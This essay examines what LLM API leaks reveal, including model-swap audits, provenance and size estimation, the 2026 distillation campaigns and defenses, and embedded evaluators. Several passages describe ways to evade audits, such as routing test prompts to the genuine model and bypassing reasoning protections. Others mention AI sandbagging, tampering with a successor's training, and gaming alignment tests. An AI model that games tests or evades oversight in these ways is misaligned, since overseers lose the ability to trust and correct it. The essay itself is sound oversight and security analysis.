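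In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much better results from text by asking very simple questions. Models asked for a random number or color return some answers more often than others, and the most common answers differ between models. Suppose the official service returns 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and a reseller's version returns it in 15 of 50. If both were running the same model, a gap that large would occur only about 3 times in 100,000.

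The researchers tried every pairing of 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with one model posing as the other. With 250 requests per audit, the test nearly always detected the swap, even between models from the same family. An audit cost less than five cents in the four cases where they calculated the price. The test can raise false alarms, because some models' favorites shift when a reseller changes only a setting or adds a hidden prompt. A reseller that recognizes the questions can also evade the test by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

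### Tracing a model to its ancestor

A company may also build its product by fine-tuning someone else's open model, which matters for safety because flaws in the original may carry over. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that uses the order of the original model's training data.

A language model assigns slightly higher probability to text it was trained on late than to text it was trained on early, and a suspect model descended from it should show the same pattern. The test measures the correlation between a text's position in the original's training order and the probability the suspect model assigns to it. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model should show no such correlation, whatever it was trained on.

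The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it can be detected reliably with enough text. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the odds of getting so strong a correlation by chance were at most 1 in 100 million. The three versions that came closest to avoiding detection had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an error in the documentation of one Pythia model, which its developers had apparently trained on a different version of the dataset from the one stated.

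The test works on a closed suspect model, even one whose interface returns only text, though that takes some extra work. But the tester needs the original model's training data in the order it was used, which very few developers publish. Outsiders can therefore check whether a closed product descends from OLMo, but not whether it descends from GPT or Claude. The researchers suggest that developers could release the order of only part of their data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

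### Whether the leaks serve safety research

Finlayson and colleagues argued that revealing the information their methods uncover does more good than harm, mainly because customers can trust a provider more if they can detect changes to its models. This argument applies to safety research only if the leaked information is relevant to safety, researchers can't get it another way, and the provider can't easily disguise it.

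A model's width has almost no bearing on safety. Knowing that a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers doesn't help predict whether it will deceive users or tell them how to make a weapon, and safety training can transform a model's behavior without changing its width. The number format matters slightly more, because compression can alter behavior in small ways, but it is mainly useful as a sign that the provider has changed something.

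An unannounced change is more relevant because earlier safety results may be out of date, though the model has not necessarily become more dangerous. Most alarms will probably come from new chips or software, but someone still has to repeat the safety tests to find out. Chauvin's group recommends using logprob tracking as a cheap alarm that prompts a closer look.

A logprob test can also miss changes it should detect. If a provider weakens a separate filter that blocks dangerous replies, the model's logprobs won't change. The test will also miss a change if the provider sends only certain kinds of requests to a different model and the test prompt isn't one of them.

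Researchers can also get most of this information without a leak. B3IT detects changes about as well as logprob tracking and costs around $2 more per year, and Miao's test identifies substitutes from a few hundred short replies. Logprobs are still more convenient, and researchers need them to detect changes to the output matrix, but this takes far more logprobs than any leading model now returns. Keeping logprobs available is probably most justified for models on which the text-based tests don't work.

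A provider that wants to hide a model change can withhold logprobs, add noise to them, or recognize the test prompts and answer them with the old model. One that forgot to announce an update will do nothing to hide it. Providers can also block tests apparently without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, though not on its own API. Chauvin and colleagues argue that deliberate evasion would risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a provider more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a large company but is unlikely to deter an anonymous reseller.

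Cai and colleagues think the most reliable solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test on a small Llama model, it reduced a busy server's token output by less than 3%. The provider would have to agree to install the environment, and users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, but they would no longer have to infer the model's identity from its outputs.

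## What the leaks add to an attacker's options

Many of the checks that outsiders use to identify a model or notice changes to it work best with logprobs, and a few can't do without them. A provider that withholds logprobs for security therefore takes something away from its honest customers. The case for restricting auxiliary endpoints in this way depends on four claims:

1. The leaked facts are valuable to an attacker.
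2. Auxiliary endpoints reveal more than ordinary text replies do.
3. Once the provider restricts them, the attacker can't get the same thing another way.
4. Honest users lose less from the restriction than it saves.

The case needs all four. For example, if a competitor can get the same benefit from ordinary replies, removing logprobs inconveniences other users without protecting anything.

### What an attacker could do with the leaked facts

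The two groups that studied OpenAI's logprobs in 2024 disagreed about how much their discovery mattered. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of recovering a model's last layer, but they feared someone would extend the attack. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harm, mainly because customers could use the same information to monitor their providers.

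These views are fairly easy to reconcile, because one is about future attacks and the other is about present uses. Khilar's toy models have since given some reason to doubt that an extension is possible, but nobody has ruled one out, so a cautious provider could restrict logprobs as a precaution. Whether that is sensible depends on what would be lost.

The facts recovered so far wouldn't help a competitor much. Someone who learns that a model is 4,096 numbers wide still lacks its training data, its training methods and nearly all its weights. Developers of open models already publish the models' widths, so a competitor can copy those. An attacker who wants a replica to practice attacks on also gains little, since the last layer is useless without the layers below it.

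Other people's text, which can leak through stolen embedding vectors or a shared cache, is much more useful to an attacker than details about the model. Protecting it means securing the vectors and keeping customers' caches separate, which does little to limit research on the model.

### Estimating a model's size from factual questions

Most people who want to know a closed model's width really want to know its size, which they can already estimate roughly from ordinary replies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the observation that a model has to store obscure facts in its weights, because it can't work out the year a small museum opened the way it can work out 17 × 23. Earlier research estimated that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model needs more parameters to know more of these facts.

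Li collected 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Many of the hard ones ask when an obscure institution was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li put the questions to open models of known size and fitted a line to their scores:

accuracy = a · log₁₀(N) + b

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. In the current version of the paper, a is 0.159, so the share of questions a model answers correctly rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

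Li estimates a closed model's size by inverting the formula, which magnifies small differences in score, so five extra points double the estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.0%, which gives an estimate of about 766 billion parameters, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.1%, which gives 1.6 trillion.

The first version, from April 2026, used 89 open models. Its estimates included 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Two other researchers reran the published code and found two serious problems.

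One was in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a difficult level. The code raised such scores to zero, although the paper stated that it didn't. This raised small models' scores more than large ones', because small models guess badly more often. The gap between them therefore looked narrower than it was, and each additional point seemed to require a much bigger model.

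The questions were the other problem. The two researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because two people or places shared a name. They also noticed a question about the founding of Oxford University, which had teachers by 1096 but received a royal charter in 1248.

Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. The two researchers rightly warned against trusting that number either, because removing the scoring rule also worsened the line's fit to the open models. In reply, the method's author recalculated the figure under a range of reasonable scoring choices and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

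| Calculation | Estimated parameters of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| First version | 9.7 trillion |
| Re-analysis with both problems fixed | 1.5 trillion |
| Range under the author's alternative choices | 1.9 to 10.4 trillion |
| Revised version | 4.7 trillion (90% band: 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) |

The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open models. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less reliable, because only two open models that large were available for calibration.

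A model's willingness to answer also affects its estimated size. With reasoning switched off, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li thinks the estimates fell because the later models decline to answer more often, not because the models shrank. A refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer.

### A lower bound from famous books

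Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives up on an exact size and gets a somewhat more reliable result. The method uses texts that appear many times in nearly every developer's training data, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models tend to have memorized more of these texts. For example, given "Alice was beginning to get very", a model that has memorized the book continues with "tired".

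Nikolić took random fragments of 37 famous texts, between 4 and 24 tokens long, and recorded how often each model supplied the right next word. A standard statistical technique then combined these hundreds of accuracy figures into a single index, z. For 19 dense open models, z predicted size well:

size in billions of parameters ≈ 41.18 · e^(0.62 · z)

An index of 0 corresponds to about 41 billion parameters and an index of 3 to about 265 billion. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. Nikolić therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound. A second lower bound comes from comparing the closed model directly with open ones. If its recall of the texts is significantly better than that of a dense model with 405 billion parameters, it probably has at least that many. Nikolić uses the higher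 of the two bounds.

The formula doesn't give good estimates for mixture-of-experts models, but the lower bounds held for all 16 that Nikolić tested. They were often very loose. The bound for one trillion-parameter model was 111 billion, while for another model it was 86% of the true size. An attacker can't tell from a closed model's replies how close the bound is to its true size.

| Closed model | Li's estimate, with 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound |
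|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (503 billion to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (334 billion to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (677 billion to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |

The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, but they agree on little. Li's estimates make GPT-4.1 the largest of the four models, while Nikolić's bound for GPT-4.1 is about a quarter of the bound for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer could safely conclude that these models have at least a hundred billion parameters, and probably several times that, but not how they rank by size. No provider has confirmed any of these numbers.

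Even so, text does at least as well as auxiliary endpoints on this question. NightVision was typically off by more than half. Its errors aren't directly comparable with Nikolić's because the tests covered different ranges of model size, but NightVision used around 400 billion tokens per model, while Nikolić used a few million.

Finlayson's group guessed from GPT-3.5 Turbo's width that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, but they couldn't determine the total. Nikolić used only text to put a lower bound of 9 billion on the total. The two studies may have tested different versions of the model.

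Both text methods are fairly easy to evade. A provider could make them underestimate its model's size by training the model to refuse obscure questions and to stop reciting famous books. Nikolić also had to exclude models whose reasoning can't be switched off, which would rule out GPT-6 Astra, but Li's questions work with reasoning on or off.

Logprobs reveal some facts that text doesn't, notably the model's exact width and the number format of its logits, but these are the facts an attacker has least use for.

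### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A thief can copy a model's abilities without knowing its size, by training another model on its replies. In Nie and colleagues' small experiment, plain text passed on almost all of a model's gain in mathematics, far more than its top 20 logprobs did. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of copying their models' abilities this way on an industrial scale.

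Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the first detailed accusation. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
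| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Most would not have looked unusual on their own. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronized traffic, then traced them through IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

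According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee that month, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions in order to harvest its models' outputs.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. By their account, the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, buying access through official APIs, cloud services, resellers and shared subscriptions.

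The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of effort than of results. Parts of the advisory are also careless. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes one of the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These mistakes don't clear the companies, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

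OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign that targeted the records of how OpenAI's models work through a problem. OpenAI keeps these records from customers because they can help others reproduce a model's abilities. The company says the operators did not break its encryption or get into its databases. Johnson (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI saw the first signs on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down.

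OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. It told CyberScoop's Johnson that it was withholding more information for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. Anthropic's February post doesn't include a response from the companies it accuses either. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the attribution on trust, although Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used.

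It is also unclear how much the accused companies gained. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this claim to defend the chip export controls it has long supported. It published no comparison of a Chinese model trained with and without Claude's outputs. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. That seems right, particularly because the size of a campaign is a poor measure of its effect. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted.

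### Whether the campaigns used auxiliary endpoints

In its February account, Anthropic describes companies collecting Claude's replies to train on directly, or using Claude to generate tasks for further training. It doesn't mention logprobs, embeddings or tokenizers. None of the tactics that the three agencies summarize requires an auxiliary endpoint. Those tactics are extracting reasoning, switching between access routes when a provider blocks one, and checking the quality of replies for signs of countermeasures.

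The attacks on Claude most clearly suggest that restricting auxiliary endpoints does not protect a model's abilities. Anthropic offered little besides text, with no embedding model and, as of April 2026, no logprobs. By Anthropic's account, three companies still made 16 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts.

The evidence is slightly less clear for other providers. GPT-4o, which the agencies list among the copied models, returned logprobs, and someone may have recorded them along with the text. The logprobs could have helped a distiller somewhat, as they did in Nie's programming test, but text worked better there too, so the logprobs would have been a convenience at most.

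The hidden reasoning that OpenAI's attackers wanted is a borderline case of an auxiliary output. It isn't part of the ordinary reply, but it is valuable because it shows, in text, how the model solves problems step by step. A ban on logprobs or embeddings would not have protected it.

### How well the new defenses work

The companies have since concentrated on protecting the reasoning, because their own tests show that training on full reasoning produces a stronger model than training on summaries. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defenses, describes an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of them, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8%.

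The full reasoning therefore added nearly nine points over the summaries. The model trained on summaries still scored well, but how much the summaries helped depends on what it could do before the training. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning over summaries in programming and defensive security work.

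Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. As 许 describes them, the measures limit access to the model's reasoning, use classifiers (programs that sort requests) to block attempts to extract it, and make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

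The reduction is impressive, but a quotation in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) shows that it measures only reasoning tokens. Distillers can still buy final answers, which every customer receives. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign that evaded its classifiers would make the reduction look larger than it is. The company calls this early evidence.

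On November 20, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the company's own measures, which combine changes to how it trains its models with new safeguards, better detection and action against accounts. O'Shei reports that in one of the company's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the number of successes in 16,000 attempts would fall from about 8,600 to 32. But a test like this can include only attacks the company knows about, and the campaign in July used a method OpenAI called novel.

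These results suggest that restrictions help when they cover the output distillers want. Withholding logprobs prevents the known methods from measuring a model's width, but it doesn't stop anyone from roughly estimating the model's size or copying its behavior. One company's defenses may also just send distillers to a less protected model. 许 reports that Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt similar measures for this reason.

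Anthropic's main argument for all this is safety. It fears that distilled models will spread dangerous biology and hacking skills without comparable safeguards. That is a good reason to worry about distillation, but it doesn't support restricting outputs that distillers don't appear to use.

### What the restrictions cost honest users

Withholding logprobs hinders researchers only a little. It disrupted at least one study in 2024, but text-based tests can replace much of the checking for model changes. The security benefit also looks small, so the main reason left to withhold logprobs is the risk that someone will find a stronger attack. A provider who takes that risk seriously might still return a few logprobs instead of none, since that limit already hides the model's width from the cheap methods.

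The defenses against distillation cost more, but they probably also save more. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that is the rate per request, a customer who sends a million harmless requests could have up to a thousand blocked. The customer would also pay for those, because since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests as long as the error rate stays below that level. Some developers also had to update their software. Anthropic lost revenue itself by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

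O'Shei, a developer, objects that customers pay for the model's reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent goes wrong, the first sign is often in its reasoning, and an operator who can't read it may not notice until the agent has done damage. This is a serious objection to hiding reasoning at all, but a weaker one to the November changes, which closed unauthorized routes to reasoning that OpenAI was already hiding.

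For outside safety researchers, the bigger danger may be that they look like distillers. Anthropic lists huge numbers of repetitive prompts concentrated in a few areas as a warning sign, and research can produce the same pattern. Nikolić used 123,000 prompts for each of five versions of Claude, or 615,000 in total, about four times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Nikolić sent them through OpenRouter, and the three agencies name such aggregators among the routes that distillers use.

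Anthropic also looks at whether the prompts would produce answers worth training on. Single words from *Alice in Wonderland* would not, but a safety evaluation of a model's hacking or reasoning skills produces the kind of work that distillers want.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, to make the stolen data less useful. A researcher wrongly suspected of distillation would notice a blocked request but not an altered reply, and could publish safety results that don't apply to the model other customers use.

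## Whether structured access can replace leaked information

A provider that can't easily tell safety researchers from distillers could close its auxiliary endpoints to everyone and, under agreed terms, show selected researchers more than any public interface does. If this worked well enough, outside researchers would have little reason to mind losing logprobs.

### What structured access means

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses the term "structured access" for arrangements in which developers keep control of an AI system and let others interact with it at arm's length. The developer has to limit how people use the system and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. By this definition, an ordinary paid API is structured access, and the leaks are gaps in it. People now mostly use the term more narrowly, for access given to selected people under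 agreed conditions.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*:

| Access | What the researcher can use | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies | Benchmarks, and searches for prompts that cause harmful replies |
| Grey-box | A few internal values, such as token probabilities or embeddings | Measuring a model's confidence, and more efficient searches for failures |
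| White-box | Weights, internal activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | Studying how the model computes its answers, and looking for abilities it normally hides |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a problem to its cause, and checking the developer's own safety tests |

Logprobs and embeddings are therefore a weak kind of grey-box access, which providers happened to sell to everyone.

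The level of access matters most when a model refuses a request. If a black-box tester asks for help with a dangerous task and the model refuses, the tester doesn't know whether it could have helped. A white-box tester can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, then ask again. Casper and colleagues point out that the tester doesn't need a copy of the weights for this. The developer can run the tester's experiments on its own servers and return the results, or let the tester work on its premises.

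Bucknall and Trager (2023) approached the question from the researchers' side in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They proposed a special "research API" with five features:

- basic facts about the model, such as its size and how the developer fine-tuned it
- logits, with control over how the model picks its tokens
- stable versions that remain available after newer ones replace them, so that others can repeat an experiment
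- fine-tuning, to test how easily someone could undo the safety training
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size, to show how behavior changes with it

Leaked information is a poor substitute for the first three. Outsiders estimate a model's size from its answers to trivia questions, infer information about its logits from a few logprobs, and run statistical tests to check whether an API still serves the same model as last month.

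### The argument for replacement

The argument for structured access is that providers can give researchers better information than leaks do, and that vetting keeps this information from attackers. If both are true, providers can close the endpoints with little harm to safety work.

NightVision would need around $400,000 worth of tokens to estimate a model's width and depth, with large errors in both, while an engineer at the company could quickly look them up. More importantly, safety researchers mostly want information that no endpoint leaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5 received early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, its unedited reasoning. Reading the reasoning let them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

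Leaks also come only from models that a company sells. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a new model internally. A misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training months before its own release to customers. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. Outsiders could not learn about those procedures from logprobs, however many they collected.

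The second step is plausible for a handful of people working on company premises, but it gets harder as the provider admits more people. Distillers have run thousands of fraudulent accounts at a time, so a provider that admitted thousands of researchers would need to check much more than their email addresses.

The third step is the doubtful one because it relies on the assumption that leaks are useful only as a source of information. A leak also lets someone check a provider without asking its permission. Structured access that depends on the provider's consent can't replace that, however much it reveals.

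### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic started first, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives almost the full argument for replacing leaked information with structured access. The company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to embedded evaluators and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

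OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups. They are METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Under OpenAI's general rules, all four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

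| Evaluator | Scope | Publication rights | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Sensitive material in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitoring planned | OpenAI's general rules | Confidential information |
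| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Two public reports | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, studying OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Its own report, with editorial control | Non-public information, and every result about models used only inside OpenAI |
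| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, as the work progresses | Confidential information |

The Anthropic terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Those for Apollo, Goodfire and METR at OpenAI come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

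The two arrangements differ considerably in depth. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but argues that it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12. The same article likens Goodfire's part to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The comparison seems fair, because making OpenAI's models safer, which Goodfire may well do, is a different job from telling the public how safe they are.

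Under one rule at OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish something important that an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential.

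Evaluators can now at least tell readers what they were not allowed to show them, which is a real improvement on the previous year. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, one agreement required the company's written approval before any publication and treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential. A looser agreement exempted noncommercial research on publicly available versions of a model.

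### What evaluators have been able to publish

METR's work on Anthropic is the best test of structured access so far, because METR has already published results. They concern the risk that AI systems will take over much of AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control.

METR's reviewers have been willing to disagree with the company that gave them access. After reading non-public material for a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's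 early warning threshold.

A disagreement like this is much more useful for the public to know about than the width of Claude's output matrix, and it could not have arisen from studying an API.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the November review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

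Readers therefore know METR's judgment and roughly how much is missing, but they can't examine most of the reasoning. They have to trust METR more than they would if the evidence were clear-cut, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both quite unsure how to interpret it, and another expert might have read it differently.

Descriptions of Anthropic's power to redact also differ. EconoTimes reported in October that Anthropic could redact only certain predefined categories, while METR wrote in November that, for this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, since METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports before its staff moved in. But the power METR described is much wider, and an evaluator would be in a better position under the narrower one.

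Developers can give outside evaluators access without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

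*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises an objection that goes beyond any one set of access terms. Evaluators can verify a claim only if a company makes a precise one, and companies rarely make precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI. There is also no settled way to measure that risk. A company may report good scores on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. If only a few insiders see the evidence, other scientists can't criticize it and the field can't develop standards. Cotra's argument is convincing for a young science whose methods themselves need testing.

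Evidence from leaks concerns less important facts than evidence from structured access and is often uncertain, but other people can check it. For example, two researchers could rerun the code behind the first size estimate for GPT-5.5, whereas nobody outside the company can check a redacted paragraph.

### Who gets in, and who pays

A provider could choose evaluators who are likely to be kind to it and stop inviting those who aren't. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with ties like these. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

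The last point is hard to answer. The companies can ask an embedded evaluator to leave, which a bank can't do to its examiner, although the companies compare the two. METR's power comes from publication, and perhaps from the embarrassment a company would face for throwing it out. The charge of dependence is weaker, given that METR has twice published disagreements with Anthropic. Those disagreements were mild, though, and came when METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither company has yet hosted an evaluator who wanted to report that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

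Funding raises similar doubts. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and never makes payment depend on a particular result. Transluce has declined payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the individual staff members.

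Some of these problems have partial remedies. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers could see any pattern of inconvenient refusals. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. That committee is part of the organization under review but is at least separate from the managers who decide on access. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Having a public body choose and pay the evaluators would remove much of the objection, but it would create other problems if the government also wanted to promote its country's AI industry.

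### The researchers who stay outside

Six people from METR work at Anthropic, and six from Apollo will work at OpenAI. By contrast, anyone with a credit card could study logprobs in 2023. Some of those people were doing work that an embedded team is unlikely to take up. One researcher, for example, was testing what chat models could infer about people from their essays. That project needed a few probabilities but no confidential information, and OpenAI would have little reason to embed the researcher.

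Apollo, METR and Transluce also concentrate on misalignment and loss of control. This is a reasonable priority when access is so scarce, but people who study medical advice, minority languages or political bias have mostly had to rely on the public interface. When parts of that interface are closed, they lose information they were using, and the structured access meant to replace it goes to other researchers.

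Even the embedded groups' findings would benefit from outside checks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that repeating a test may require access to the weights. A published score might depend on a small choice in the test that nobody else can examine.

### Timing, and whether it is the same model

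Embedded evaluators work on a timescale of months. Transluce's six weeks of work will run from early December into January, and OpenAI will then review the report before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. That would be a great improvement on a single visit. But an hourly logprob check makes about 2,200 measurements a quarter for a few cents, and can detect a change on the day it happens.

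The evaluators can learn things that the hourly check doesn't reveal, such as the reason for the change. An outsider who detects an unexplained change could ask an embedded team to look into it, and the team would know which day's records to request.

Neither evaluators nor companies can easily prove to the public that the inspected model is the one customers use. An honest report could still describe a version that the company has since replaced. Transluce's terms further limit what the public can learn, because it may examine an internal model but can publish results only for released ones.

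Embedded evaluators could close much of this gap by inspecting the servers as well as the model. GovAI's paper recommends that they examine how AI agents inside the company are monitored and what permissions they have, which would be a step toward inspecting the servers. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, who would themselves depend on the company's own systems for information about what was running.

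### Protection for research without an invitation

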